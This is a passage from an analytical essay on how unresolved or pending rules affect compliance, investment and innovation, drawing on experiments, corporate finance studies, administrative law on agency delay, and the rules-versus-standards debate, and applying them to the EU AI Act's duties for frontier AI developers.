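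Doubt about the penalty itself seems to have the opposite effect. In *The Virtues of Uncertainty in Law*, Baker, Harel and Kugler (2004) gave 44 students at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem 40 shekels each, then worth about $8. In each of 27 rounds, a student could keep that sum or take another 30 shekels and risk a fine of between 35 and 70. The chance of detection ranged from 5% to 60%, and two rounds picked at random determined the final payment.

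In some rounds the students knew the fine and the chance of detection exactly. In others they knew only that each could take one of two values, and they were told the odds only some of the time. The experimenters kept the averages constant. In general, the less the students knew, the less often they took the extra money. Harel had earlier predicted the opposite, that people would prefer an uncertain punishment to a certain one of the same average size.

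The two findings are compatible, because the Jerusalem students always knew which choice could bring a fine and were unsure only about the consequences. That kind of doubt is harmless in Baker and Raskolnikov's model, and this experiment suggests that it may even strengthen deterrence. The evidence is thin, since the experiment involved only 44 students making small bets, and the researchers called the work preliminary.

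### Reading a rule in one's own favour

Feldman and Smith (2013) argue in *Behavioral Equity* that people commit many wrongs without fully intending to, or without noticing that they are breaking the law. They dispute the common assumption among economists that vague law mainly troubles schemers, who can't be sure that their loophole will hold. People tend to find arguments for the answer they want more persuasive, which psychologists call motivated reasoning, and a vague rule gives them more arguments to choose from. On this account, vagueness can also lower compliance among well-meaning people, such as an engineer who sincerely believes that an incident was too minor to report.

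The classic evidence that people read a case in their own favour comes from an experiment on settling a legal claim. Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer (1995) gave pairs of participants the same case materials and asked them to negotiate a settlement. Some pairs learned who was on which side before reading, and others only afterwards. Pairs who knew their sides in advance were less likely to settle, which the researchers attributed to this bias.

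When Hoeppner and Svenja Hippel repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory, they found the same pattern but a much smaller effect. Their statistical comparison also made it considerably more credible that there was no effect at all. They still considered the replication a success, partly because participants' self-serving weighing of the legal arguments accounted for the whole effect of knowing one's side. The mechanism is probably real, but the 1995 result likely overstates how much it affects the way companies read rules. However, a company's lawyers always know whose side they are on before they read a rule, which is the condition that produced the bias.

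Motivated reasoning need not make every vague rule worse. Lawmakers sometimes want people to think less about the law, and uncertainty can help with that. Feldman and Lifshitz (2011), in *Behind the Veil of Legal Uncertainty*, asked members of a representative panel of Israelis how they would hire someone. Employers can save money by classifying a worker as an independent contractor, and the researchers varied how certain it was that the law would grant this advantage. Uncertain advantages swayed reported choices less than certain ones, especially among people with no strong initial preference.

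Uncertainty in this study weakened a legal incentive that the researchers regarded as a distortion. The AI Act creates similar uncertainty by letting the Commission designate systemic-risk models. A developer that trains its model with just under 10^25 operations might still face the heavier duties, so it has less reason to design the model around the threshold. By the same logic, uncertainty about a duty should weaken companies' incentive to fulfil it, even when the law wants them to.

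The participants also expected uncertain advantages to influence other people, but played down the effect on themselves. They may have described themselves as more principled than they are. This is a reason to be cautious about all studies that ask people what they would do, including Feldman and Teichman's, and to give more weight to experiments with real money.

### What a clear instruction does

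If vagueness leads people to weigh a rule against their own interests, a clear instruction might stop them from weighing anything. Hoeft, Kurschilgen and Mill (2025), in *Norms as obligations*, tested this with an online game in which one player's choice determines both players' payoffs. The chooser knows their own payoff from each option. The other player's payoff depends on chance, but the chooser can find it out for free before deciding. Some participants received no instruction, some were told to make the choice that served them, and some were told to make a sacrifice.

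Participants largely followed the instruction even when it required a sacrifice. They also looked up the other player's payoff less often than people given no instruction, although looking was free and their choice could hurt someone. The researchers connect this to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who argued that a legitimate rule replaces a person's own weighing of reasons rather than adding one more reason to weigh.

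The experiment had no vague instruction, so it provides little direct evidence about unresolved rules. It does suggest that a precise definition of a serious incident might lead developers to report even embarrassing incidents, because they would no longer decide what counts. But they might also stop asking whether incidents outside the definition were dangerous. An unsettled definition keeps that question open, but only developers that want the answer will pursue it.

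Detailed instructions could also do harm by encouraging people to do the minimum. Feldman and Smith distinguish compliance, which means following specific rules, from performance, which means doing the job well. They argue that overly specific rules can crowd out people's own motivation to do good work, but that narrow rules are usually worth this drawback where evasion is the greater danger, as in much of tax law.

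Boussalis, Feldman and Smith (2018), in *Experimental analysis of the effect of standards on compliance and performance*, tested the idea by asking people to edit a document. The task had eight versions, which varied whether the instructions were general or detailed, whether they appealed to good faith, and whether participants faced a review of their work. Because people could edit more or less thoroughly and in different ways, the researchers could measure performance separately from compliance.

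The researchers expected detailed instructions combined with a review to improve compliance but damage performance and trust. Instead, detailed instructions led to better performance than vague ones. The researchers took this to apply where people need information and guidance, as editors do. Writing an incident report for a regulator is probably such a task, because a developer can't guess which facts the AI Office needs. Deciding how to test a new model for dangerous abilities fits less well, since the developer usually knows more about the model than the regulator does, and a detailed checklist could stop the developer's staff from looking further.

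### From minutes to years

All of these experiments differ from an AI developer's situation in ways that could change the result. Most compare a vague rule with a clear one. They include almost nothing like a pending rule, where an authority has promised an answer but people must act before it arrives. Participants also could not ask the authority for its view, lobby it or wait for its answer, as a company can.

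The sessions were also short. The average traffic-light session took twelve minutes, including other tasks, and each participant encountered the light once. A single short session cannot show whether people come to interpret a rule more in their own favour over the years, as Raskolnikov suspects lawyers do.

Participants mostly decided for themselves, for small sums or none, whereas in a frontier developer an engineer may notice an incident, a lawyer may interpret the duty and an executive may decide whether to report. A cautious lawyer can correct an engineer's convenient reading of the duty, but a lawyer who wants to please the executive can give that reading a respectable justification. A company also deals with the same regulator repeatedly, which gives it a reason to protect its reputation that an anonymous online worker does not have. Finding out whether developers read their reporting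 duties narrowly requires looking at what they have reported.

Researchers could close some of these gaps at modest cost. They could recruit compliance staff to decide over several weeks which incidents to report, under a reporting rule with one undefined term. Some groups would learn the definition at the start, and others after one week or four. Every group would get the same definition, and participants would state beforehand what they expected it to be. If groups with the same expectations reported less the longer they waited, the difference would be an effect of delay independent of expectations. The researchers could then ask each group how much it trusted the authority and check whether reporting recovered once the definition was known.

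## What companies do while rules are pending

In the penalty models, each company chooses its conduct once, under whatever uncertainty exists at the time. A real company can often put off an expensive decision until the rule is clearer, and being able to wait is worth money.

### The value of waiting

Suppose a company is considering a project it cannot undo, such as a factory or a data centre, that costs 100. A rule due next year will make the project worth either 160 or 60, with equal chance. If the company invests now, it gains 60 or loses 40, for an average gain of 10. If it waits a year, it can invest only if the rule turns out well, so it gains 60 half the time and loses nothing otherwise. That averages 30, or about 27 today at a discount rate of 10%, so the company does better to wait.

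If the company knew that the rule would make the project worth 110, the average of the two outcomes, it would invest today, because waiting would only postpone a gain of 10. The project's expected value is the same whether the rule is settled or pending, so the year's delay comes from the rule being unresolved. This is an effect on investment, not on compliance.

Waiting has value only if the company might regret the investment. If the rule would make the project worth 120 or 100, the average is still 110, but the company can't lose money and has no reason to wait. Competition can also make waiting too expensive. In the first example, the company should invest at once if waiting a year would let rivals take more than 38 of the 160. Frontier AI developers race each other to release models, so they probably have less reason to wait than a utility planning a power station.

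A longer delay does more damage here, unlike in the basic penalty models. If the rule takes three years instead of one, waiting is still worth about 23, so the company keeps waiting and the project starts two years later.

Money spent on compliance can be hard to recover. A developer that builds an incident-reporting system around a draft definition may have to rebuild it when the final definition comes out. Waiting is sensible if the duty doesn't apply yet, because it avoids that waste. Once the duty applies, waiting is a breach, and the company will weigh the expected fine against the cost of building the system twice.

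Bernanke (1983) and McDonald and Siegel (1986) set out versions of this theory, and research on economic policy uncertainty has since tested it. Much of that research measures uncertainty by counting newspaper articles. Jiawei Wang, in *Waiting or Acting*, describes a climate policy index that counts articles in eight leading US newspapers from 2000 to 2021 that mention uncertainty together with words for climate and for government policy. Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016) built the best-known index for economic policy as a whole. Their index has the same value for every company at any given time, so on its own it can't show whether companies with more at stake in pending rules invest less than others. Uncertainty also tends to rise in recessions, when companies invest less anyway.

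### Forty-three thousand proposals

*Follow the Pipeline*, by Suzanne Chang, Joseph Kalmenovitz and Alejandro Lopez-Lira, measures each company's exposure to pending rules. It reconstructs the history of almost 43,000 proposals since 1995 from the Unified Agenda, in which US federal agencies report twice a year on every rule they are developing. The average proposal spent 29 months pending. Of the proposals that agencies had resolved by spring 2023, they had turned 67% into final rules, after an average of 21 months, and withdrawn 30%, after an average of 41 months. They had also put about a quarter on hold for at least a year.

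To match proposals to companies, the researchers used an algorithm to sort the text of the proposals into 100 topics, such as securities or Medicare, and then ran it on transcripts of companies' quarterly calls with investors. A company's exposure is the amount of pending rulemaking on each topic, weighted by the topic's share of the call and summed across topics. If 60% of a company's call concerns a topic with 50 pending proposals and 40% concerns a topic with 10, its exposure is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 10 = 34. The method works even if executives never mention regulation, a subject many of them avoid.

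The analysis covers 2008 to 2021 and compares each company with itself over time. The strictest version also removes any trend that affected a company's whole industry in a given quarter. The analysis controls for size, cash flow, debt, growth prospects, the range of topics the company discussed, its political risk and the number of paperwork rules it already faced. Companies with more pending proposals tended to have lighter current burdens, so omitting that last control would have hidden part of the effect.

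Exposed companies spent more and earned less. The table shows the change associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure, as a percentage of the company's total assets. Figures in parentheses are too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

| Outcome | All proposals | More significant | Less significant | More likely to become final | Less likely to become final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of goods sold | +0.31 | +0.36 | +0.22 | +0.70 | (+0.07) |
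| Overhead | +0.10 | +0.24 | (+0.04) | +0.25 | (+0.08) |
| Net income | −0.11 | −0.45 | (−0.01) | −0.22 | (−0.13) |

The cost increases in the first column are roughly 2% of the average sampled company's spending under each heading. Rules already in force had an effect only 20% to 30% larger than that of pending rules, which is surprising given that a third of the pending rules never took effect.

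The researchers attribute these costs mainly to companies anticipating the rules. Companies reacted more strongly to "significant" proposals, meaning those that raise novel legal issues or would affect the economy by at least $100 million a year. They also seemed to react more to proposals that were more likely to be adopted. Both patterns suggest that companies were responding to what they expected the rules to require.

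However, the evidence on adoption is weaker than the researchers suggest. They describe the effects of unlikely proposals as close to zero, but the estimates for overhead and net income are about as large as those for all proposals together, though much less precise. Likely and unlikely proposals clearly differ only in their estimated effect on cost of goods sold, so doubt about adoption may also have affected costs.

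A one-standard-deviation rise in a company's exposure to proposed rules was associated with a fall in capital spending of about 0.09% of assets, or roughly 4% of the average company's investment. For unusual proposals, whose mix of topics differed more from the issuing agency's usual work, the fall was 0.29% of assets, or around 12% of average investment, while ordinary proposals had no detectable effect. Companies also built up more cash, especially when they were exposed to unusual proposals.

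Chang and colleagues reason that companies struggle to interpret an unfamiliar proposal or to guess whether the agency will adopt it, so they postpone projects until they know more. This part of the study supports an independent effect of doubt, because the waiting theory predicts that investment will respond to doubt as well as to expected cost.

### How much the fall in investment proves

Unusual proposals may also be more burdensome than ordinary ones, and the comparison doesn't hold burden constant. In slides from 2024, the researchers said investment might fall because companies wait for uncertainty to resolve or because rising costs make projects less valuable. A company that cancels a factory because it expects a costly rule is responding to the rule's expected content, but its accounts look the same as those of a company waiting for a decision.

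The researchers also acknowledge that pending rules don't fall on companies at random. A struggling industry might cut investment and attract new regulation at the same time. The researchers' controls reduce this problem but cannot rule it out.

Kalmenovitz listed *Follow the Pipeline* as a working paper in 2024, and the June 2024 version appears to be the latest. At least one finding changed between drafts. The August 2023 draft reported that exposed companies spent more on lobbying. The 2024 version reports that exposure didn't change whether a company lobbied, and that those that did lobby spent about $98,000 a year less for each standard deviation increase in exposure. The researchers suggest that lobbying is less worthwhile when a company faces many proposals at once.

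The effect on costs was 30% to 78% smaller for companies above the median size in their industry. In the largest fifth, exposure had no detectable effect on the cost of goods sold, and overhead fell slightly. The biggest technology companies would belong to that group, so the average effects probably overstate how much pending rules cost them.

The proposals also weren't binding yet, so they resemble the AI Act's postponed high-risk rules more than its duty to report serious incidents, which already applies. A company can lawfully wait to act on a proposal, so the study can't show what companies do when they must comply with a rule they cannot fully interpret.

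Wang, Wurgler and Zhang, in *Policy Uncertainty Reduces Green Investment*, come closer to separating the effect of uncertainty from the effect of a policy's content. Chinese cities adjust subsidies for environmental investment as air pollution changes, and the weather affects pollution. The weather therefore makes subsidies less predictable in some cities than in others, regardless of local companies or how generous officials want to be. Companies in cities where the weather made subsidies more uncertain spent less on green research, applied for fewer green patents and employed fewer researchers. Because the uncertainty comes from the weather, this is a more convincing test than the American one, but it concerns subsidies, which companies can ignore without breaking a rule.

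### Approval without clear criteria

Medical devices offer evidence on what happens when a regulator explains what it wants. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration must approve high-risk devices before companies can sell them. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, found that the first device of its kind spent 34% (7.2 months) longer in approval than later ones. She estimated that this delay costs at least 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. Earlier studies of drugs had found the opposite, that the first entrant tends to have an advantage with the regulator.

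Stern found that FDA approval times for medical devices had little to do with how novel the technology was. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, an account of a talk Stern gave, attributes the delay to the FDA being unsure how to assess the results of different kinds of studies and companies being unsure which data to collect. After the FDA published formal guidance on nine types of device, approval times for later entrants fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months.

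The drop is almost as large as the first device's disadvantage, which fits the explanation that missing criteria caused much of the delay. But the FDA may publish guidance once it has learned enough to review a type of device quickly, in which case some of the improvement would have come anyway. Guidance may also set a lighter requirement than cautious reviewers had been applying, and some of the improvement would then come from the lighter requirement rather than from clarity. Still, of the studies of companies, this one comes closest to showing what an authority gains by answering an open question.

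Clear rules may matter most in the newest fields. *How does Regulatory Uncertainty Shape the Innovation Process?* examined nanomedicine, which uses extremely small particles to deliver drugs or diagnose disease, after the FDA released a 2007 report on how it would regulate the field. The uncertainty slowed the move from research to technical applications only for emerging topics, apparently because business activity fell. Similarly, in the American investment data, only unfamiliar proposals had an effect.

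*Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* (Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen, 2026), a review that the Brookings Institution published in April, includes these two health studies in its evidence. It responds to an executive order by President Trump against "burdensome" state AI laws. The review finds mixed evidence on regulation itself. A study of 61 countries found that companies heavily exposed to European markets lost an average of 8% of their profits after the EU's data protection law took effect, but other research found growing demand for privacy technology. According to the review, the evidence on regulatory uncertainty is much more consistent and shows that uncertainty discourages investment and innovation, especially in smaller firms.

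The distinction between a rule's burden and its uncertainty is useful, but the review applies it loosely. One of the studies it relies on concerns uncertainty about monetary policy, which affects companies mainly through their access to finance. The review also suggests that companies may have turned to safer products under the data protection law partly because they didn't know how to comply, so the effects of the law's content are hard to separate from the effects of doubt about it. An older review, *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation in the United States*, also concluded that policy uncertainty can stifle innovation, but that flexible regulations generally help it. If both findings are right, an open standard can give companies room to innovate without discouraging them, provided they can roughly predict how the authority will apply it.

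### Companies that go ahead anyway

The Brookings review leaves out research that points the other way. In *Waiting or Acting*, published in Management Science, Wang found that polluting American companies did more green innovation and research when environmental regulation became less certain. Companies with worse prospects might create uncertainty by lobbying, or react to it differently, so she used political polarization in congressional votes on the environment to isolate uncertainty that individual companies hadn't caused. This approach supported the result, as did her study of how companies responded when the government proposed a new rule on power-plant emissions in 2018.

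Wang explains this with growth options, which are small investments that give a company the chance to make larger ones later. In the earlier example, suppose the company can carry out the project next year only if it spends 20 on research now. If the project will be worth either 160 or 60, the research is worth about 27, so the company pays for it. If the company knew that the project would be worth 110, the research would lead to a gain of 10 next year, worth about 9 today, and the company wouldn't pay for it. Uncertainty can therefore make a company less likely to build a factory but more likely to fund the research that comes before it.

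Banks followed a similar order when they responded to the proposed American version of Basel III, an international agreement on how much capital banks must hold. Hendricks, Neilson and colleagues (2023), in *Anticipatory Effects around Proposed Regulation*, found that banks first lobbied and adjusted their financial reporting, and only later changed their business models. The early steps were probably cheaper and easier to reverse. They were also attempts to influence the rule or to look better under it, so a company that seems to be waiting for a rule may already be responding to it.

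The growth-option account doesn't explain all the findings. Wang, Wurgler and Zhang found that uncertainty reduced green research in China, while Jiawei Wang found that it increased green research in the United States. The difference may lie in what was uncertain. An unpredictable subsidy makes research harder to finance, whereas an unpredictable emissions rule mostly affects how valuable the results will be. Neither study tested this explanation, so it remains unclear whether uncertainty increases or reduces research.

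Unresolved rules could lead an AI developer to increase some safety spending and delay the rest. It might run several kinds of tests if it doesn't know which ones the AI Office will expect, since each costs little compared with a delayed release. It might also put off building an expensive secure facility until it knows what the Commission considers adequate.

Uncertainty can also change which companies enter a field. In Stern's data, the share of financially constrained companies was 25% to 52% lower among makers of first devices than among later entrants, according to Smith School of Business. Interviews in *Stuck in translation*, a study of digital health, described how a lack of specific rules instead kept out large drug and device companies because their compliance departments put caution first. The two findings are compatible if small companies lack the money to wait for approval and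 large ones have more to lose from a mistake. If the most cautious companies stay out of an unsettled field, average conduct there will get worse even if no company changes its behavior.

### Spending is easier to see than compliance

Almost all of this research measures money or timing. A rise in overhead could mean that a company hired safety engineers, paid for legal opinions or prepared to argue that the rule doesn't cover it. Capital spending shows even less about whether a company is obeying existing rules, since it can postpone a factory while following all of them or invest heavily while neglecting them. Stern's approval times measure how quickly a company satisfied the regulator, not how safe the device was.

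*Navigating Medical Device Certification* provides some rare evidence on how companies behave, from 22 interviews with device makers, consultants, certifiers and others. Many called the rules unclear, complex or inconsistent. An investor saw an advantage in this, because "you can build your own story" that a product belongs in class I, which has the lowest risk and the lightest requirements. Others said the definition of a medical device was so vague that many innovators realized too late that it covered their product.

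Both cases would be undercompliance if an authority later decided that the rule applied to the company, but they call for different responses. Better guidance would help innovators who didn't know the rules applied to them, while a company with a convenient explanation for not complying might need an inspection. The interviews can't show how common either case was, or how many companies would have misclassified their products even under a clear definition.

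Regulators' own records could help show how unsettled rules affect safety. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers linked FDA records, patents and health insurance claims to study what happened when the FDA relaxed its requirements for some devices. More new devices reached the market, and severe adverse events didn't increase. They declined for mature technologies and where companies faced more legal liability. The study measured harm to patients as well as innovation, but it compared stricter rules with looser ones. Research on unsettled rules has hardly begun to measure safety this way.

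## Administrative law on delay and on waiting

Studies of companies rarely manage to separate the cost of an unsettled rule from the cost of the rule that companies expect. American judges have to try to separate the two when someone sues a federal agency for delay, because there is often no final rule to challenge.

### The American duty to act in reasonable time

The Administrative Procedure Act, the US law on how federal agencies make rules and decide cases, requires an agency to conclude a matter "within a reasonable time". It also lets courts compel action that an agency has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2018 report *Agency Delay*, a court can compel only a specific action that the law requires the agency to take. The Interior Department once began reviewing its environmental procedures, then let the review lapse for more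 than six years. A court refused to make the department finish because Congress had told it to review the procedures but not to complete a review.

Judges can order an agency to make a decision but can't dictate what it decides. For example, they can set a deadline for a rule on toxic dust without choosing how much dust it allows. A plaintiff who wins therefore gets a decision, but may dislike it. This comes close to treating the lack of a settled rule as a wrong in itself, whatever the rule eventually says.

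The usual test comes from a 1984 case, *Telecommunications Research & Action Center v. FCC*, which lawyers call TRAC. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, listed six considerations:

- A "rule of reason" governs how long an agency may take.
- If Congress gave a timetable, it helps define what is reasonable.
- Delay is less tolerable when health and welfare are at stake than in economic regulation.
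- The court should consider how an order would affect the agency's more urgent or competing work.
- It should also consider whose interests the delay harms, and how badly.
- It need not find that the agency acted in bad faith.

The length of the delay usually counts most. Judges often find a wait of more than two or three years unreasonable, but there is no fixed limit. The TRAC plaintiffs had waited five years for the Federal Communications Commission to decide whether the telephone company AT&T owed its customers refunds. They still lost, mainly because the agency assured the court that it was now moving quickly. One critic argues that judges can use the test to reach almost any result.

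A chemical workers' union had more success against the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which had spent almost six years on a new limit for workers' exposure to cadmium, a toxic metal. The agency blamed scarce resources and the deadlines Congress had set for other rules. The D.C. Circuit called six years extraordinarily long given the health risks, and ordered the agency to issue a final rule within several months.

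Barr Laboratories, which had applied to sell generic drugs, lost despite what looked like a stronger claim. Congress had given the Food and Drug Administration 180 days to process such applications, and the agency admitted that it had repeatedly missed that deadline. The D.C. Circuit refused to intervene because the agency was behind on all the applications, so an order would have moved Barr to the front of the queue and everyone else back one place. Two other federal appeals courts, the Ninth and Tenth Circuits, hold that judges must order an agency to act once it has missed a deadline set by Congress.

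These cases are weaker evidence about unresolved rules than they first appear. Employers in the cadmium case already had a limit to follow, although it was out of date, so the workers suffered from a lax rule rather than an unclear one. A 1983 case that a power company brought against the Interstate Commerce Commission is more relevant. The judges wrote that long delays weaken people's trust in an agency and leave companies planning around a decision that may never come, but they did not measure either harm. Purely economic harm also counts for less than a danger to health under the TRAC test, so a developer who complained that an open question made planning difficult would have a weaker case than people whom an unregulated model put at risk.

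### The European action for failure to act

The closest equivalent in EU law is Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows member states and EU institutions to sue an institution that fails to act when the Treaties require it to. The claimant must first call on the institution to act. If the institution has not stated its position within two months, the claimant has another two months to go to court. An institution can usually end the case by stating a position, even a refusal, which the claimant must then challenge separately. If the claimant wins, the court declares the failure unlawful and the institution has to remedy it.

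Sweden won such a case over a missing definition. A 2012 regulation on biocides, which include disinfectants and pest-control products, required the European Commission to set scientific criteria for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones. The Commission missed the deadline of 13 December 2013, arguing that it first needed to assess the criteria's impact. In December 2015 the EU's General Court held that the duty was clear, precise and unconditional, and that the Commission had breached it. The Commission adopted the criteria in September 2017, nearly four years late.

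Companies have a narrower right to sue. They can complain only that an institution failed to address an act to them, and recommendations and opinions don't count. A developer that sued the Commission for not explaining what counts as a serious incident for a model would almost certainly lose, because guidelines aren't binding and the Commission doesn't address them to any one company. A member state or the European Parliament would have a better chance, but would need to show that the Commission had a definite duty to produce the guidance.

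### How late agencies are

A lawsuit over one rule shows little about how common delay is. Gersen and O'Connell (2008), in *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, assembled data on American rulemaking and found that Congress set deadlines for only about 8% of rules, and that agencies often missed them. Yidi Wu (2025), in *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation*, cites their finding that agencies finished an average of 386 days after the deadline, or 508 days for significant rules. The Environmental Protection Agency was late with 256 of the 338 actions that the Clean Air Act required.

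Deadlines sped agencies up by only a few months on average. The true effect may be somewhat larger, because Congress tends to set deadlines for more important rules, which probably take longer anyway. Gersen and O'Connell found that agencies facing a deadline were more likely to issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has had its usual chance to comment. A deadline for one rule can also pull staff away from other work.

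Congress has occasionally gone further and written the consequence of delay into the law, in what lawyers call a hammer provision. A 1984 hazardous waste law banned certain disposal methods if the agency had not regulated them in time. A 1990 food labeling law made the agency's proposed rules final if it missed the deadline. The Congressional Research Service describes hammers as fairly effective. But one case study found that the agency neglected other duties, left decisions to junior staff and arguably lacked time to settle some of the science.

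A hammer does more for companies than an ordinary deadline because they know in advance what will apply if the agency does nothing. Yidi Wu prefers to reward agencies that issue rules on time by having courts review those rules less strictly. This would also shorten the time companies spend waiting for lawsuits to end. Wu concedes that agencies might make worse rules under less strict review.

Many American scholars argue that rulemaking has slowed, or "ossified", because agencies must publish a proposal, consider comments and prepare for lawsuits. Yackee and Yackee (2010), in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, tested this on federal rules from 1983 to 2006 and found little support for it. Agencies issued many rules fairly quickly, and procedural requirements may even have sped up rulemaking, although that effect seemed to fade or reverse as proposals aged. The GW Regulatory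 Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, a reply to a later study by the same researchers, argues that people who know an agency's work can best judge when its rulemaking is too slow, and that many of them consider ossification a serious problem.

Part of the disagreement may come from what each side counts. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) explains that the Yackees timed non-routine rules that agencies had started, which leaves out rules that agencies never began. Their separate study, *From Legislation to Regulation*, covered more than forty years and found that agencies had issued binding rules in response to fewer than half of the laws that authorized them to regulate. Even when Congress clearly ordered a rule, agencies failed to produce one in a large minority of cases. An agency can therefore be quick with the rules it chooses to write and still leave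 important questions open for years. If priorities cause more of the delay than procedure does, simplifying the procedure won't settle those questions.

### Postponing a rule that is already final

An agency can also create uncertainty about a final rule by delaying it. In *Unreasonable Delays*, Heinzerling (2018) describes how the Trump administration postponed dozens of final Obama-era rules, some indefinitely. Every administration since Reagan's had held back some of its predecessor's rules, and Reagan's lawyers had argued that delaying a rule did not count as rulemaking, so agencies could skip public comment.

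American courts have consistently treated postponing a rule as changing it. In 1982 a federal appeals court reasoned that a rule without an effective date never binds anyone. If agencies could change the date freely, they could adopt a rule through the full procedure and then effectively repeal it by postponing it forever. Changing the date therefore normally requires the same notice and comment as changing the text. In 2017 the Environmental Protection Agency argued that courts could not review a 90-day pause in its limits on methane from oil and gas facilities, but the D.C. Circuit rejected the argument.

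If the date is part of what a rule requires, a lawful postponement makes the rule more lenient for a while, but companies still know what they must do and when. The rule becomes unresolved only if they have reason to doubt the new date, and the first postponement may give them one. EU lawmakers moved the AI Act's high-risk dates by passing a new regulation, the AI Omnibus. This avoided the legal fault that Heinzerling describes, but it did not avoid doubt about the new dates.

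### Paying for an answer now or later

An authority may have good reasons to leave a question open. Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor and economist, gave the best-known account of them in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). Lawmakers can write a rule, which settles what the law requires before anyone acts, or a general standard, which leaves judges or officials to work that out when a case comes up. A rule costs more to write, but companies then need less legal advice and officials can decide cases more cheaply.

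Suppose defining a term costs 100. Without the definition, each company decision that depends on the term needs legal advice costing 3 instead of 1. One decision in ten reaches the authority, which spends 10 on it instead of 4. The definition therefore saves 2.6 per decision and recovers its cost after 39 decisions. If companies make 30 such decisions a year, a definition that becomes obsolete after one year saves only 78 and is not worth writing, but one that lasts two years saves 156 and is worth writing.

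Kaplow put most weight on how often a question arises. By that measure, the case for settling questions in advance varies across the AI Act. The Commission will rarely need to decide whether to designate a particular model as posing systemic risk, and each model may raise new issues, so leaving that judgment open does little harm. But developers may have to ask many times a year whether an event counts as a serious incident, and a definition would serve all of them.

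The calculations also leave out how a definition affects conduct. Kaplow argued that people are more likely to follow the law when they can find out cheaply what it requires, so a definition can be worth its cost because it improves compliance, even if it saves little on lawyers. The traffic-light experiment is consistent with this. The two methods also put the cost on different people, since an authority that writes no definition saves its own money while each company pays to make its own guess.

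Kaplow's standards also get their meaning from decided cases. If the authority decides no cases, nobody works out the meaning and the uncertainty remains. His argument therefore supports an open standard that an authority actively applies much more than a definition that the authority has promised but not delivered. Companies may put off forming their own view of the term because they expect the official definition to replace it.

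### Warnings in place of rules

Tim Wu (2011), in *Agency Threats*, argues that agencies should sometimes steer companies without making law. By threats he means warning letters, speeches and private meetings in which officials make clear what conduct could bring a regulatory response. He thinks they work best while an industry is changing quickly and the facts are unclear, as after the invention of a new technology. A formal rule at that stage would fix a poorly informed answer for years and invite long court battles, while doing nothing would leave the public without a say in a critical period. He finds informal methods much harder to justify in a settled industry.

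His main example is a 2004 speech by Michael Powell, then chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who told internet providers to let users reach the applications of their choice. The agency then investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that was allegedly blocking internet calls. The company paid $15,000 to settle, without admitting wrongdoing.

Brito (2014), in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, uses the Madison River case against Wu. Powell had made no rule, and in 2010 a court held that the FCC lacked the power to enforce similar principles against a much larger company, Comcast. Madison River had therefore paid to settle an accusation that might have failed in court. Brito also thinks Wu offers a false choice between a premature rule and doing nothing, because an agency can hold an inquiry, run workshops or use emergency procedures. The FCC eventually held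 an inquiry and made a rule, so it could have started with the inquiry.

Brito is right that an agency short of facts should look for them, but a warning gives companies guidance that an inquiry doesn't provide while it lasts. In the terms of the earlier worked example, a warning could narrow the range of requirements that a company considers possible from between 4 and 16 to between 8 and 12, and the company would go from taking no care to taking 12 units. The range stays wide if companies don't believe the warning, either because they think the agency has no power to act or because they expect it to change its mind soon.

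Secrecy is a further problem. *Ruling by bullying* (Álvarez Ugarte, 2026) examines it for internet companies. Research in many industries shows that threats of regulation change what companies do, but officials often make these threats in private, where nobody else can judge whether they are fair. The paper proposes more disclosure of routine contacts between officials and companies instead of a ban. For frontier AI, disclosure would also reduce uncertainty across the industry. If the AI Office tells one developer in a meeting that it expects a report on a certain kind of failure, only that developer becomes less uncertain. Publishing the same advice, without the company's name, would settle the point for all developers and stop rivals from drifting toward a more convenient reading.

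### AI rules that technology overtook

The short history of AI regulation gives some support to the worry that an early answer will be a bad one. In *A Moving Target*, written just after the US Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025, Leicht argues that EU lawmakers repeatedly wrote rules for a technology that had already changed. They began with rules for finished systems. When general-purpose models became important, they added thresholds for training compute and duties that apply before release. Developers then began to get much of a model's ability from computing power used while it answers, which a count of training operations does not include.

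More efficient training also weakens compute thresholds. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of ability every year. A model that took 4 × 10^25 operations to train in 2024 would take 10^25 in 2026 and half that in 2027. It would then fall below the AI Act's threshold for systemic-risk models, though its abilities would be the same. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, also used compute thresholds, and Leicht believes it would have had similar trouble identifying the most advanced models.

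An outdated threshold, however, is a fault in a rule's content. Developers still knew whether their models were above the threshold, even if it was set in the wrong place. Omitting the number would have avoided that mistake, but providers and the AI Office would have had to assess every large model from scratch. The drafters of the AI Act also expected the number to become outdated. Providers can contest the presumption it creates, and the Commission must amend it when needed to keep up with better algorithms or hardware. These provisions, along with the Commission's power to designate smaller models, make the rule somewhat less clear but its errors easier to fix.

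Neuillé (2025) gives a faster example from China in *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation*. On 25 November 2022, China's internet regulator issued rules on "deep synthesis" (AI-generated or altered content) that required providers to label such content and tell users about it. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later. The regulator adopted new measures on generative AI in May 2023, and they took effect that August. Neuillé concludes that technology had made the first rules obsolete, down to their terminology.

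The 2023 measures require providers to label images and videos in accordance with the 2022 rules, so the regulator kept its earlier approach and built on it. Companies had to adjust to two sets of rules within a year, which was a real burden. But those that had already built labelling tools could keep using them, and the public had some protection in the meantime. If the regulator had waited, it would have had less to build on and no experience of enforcing a labelling duty.

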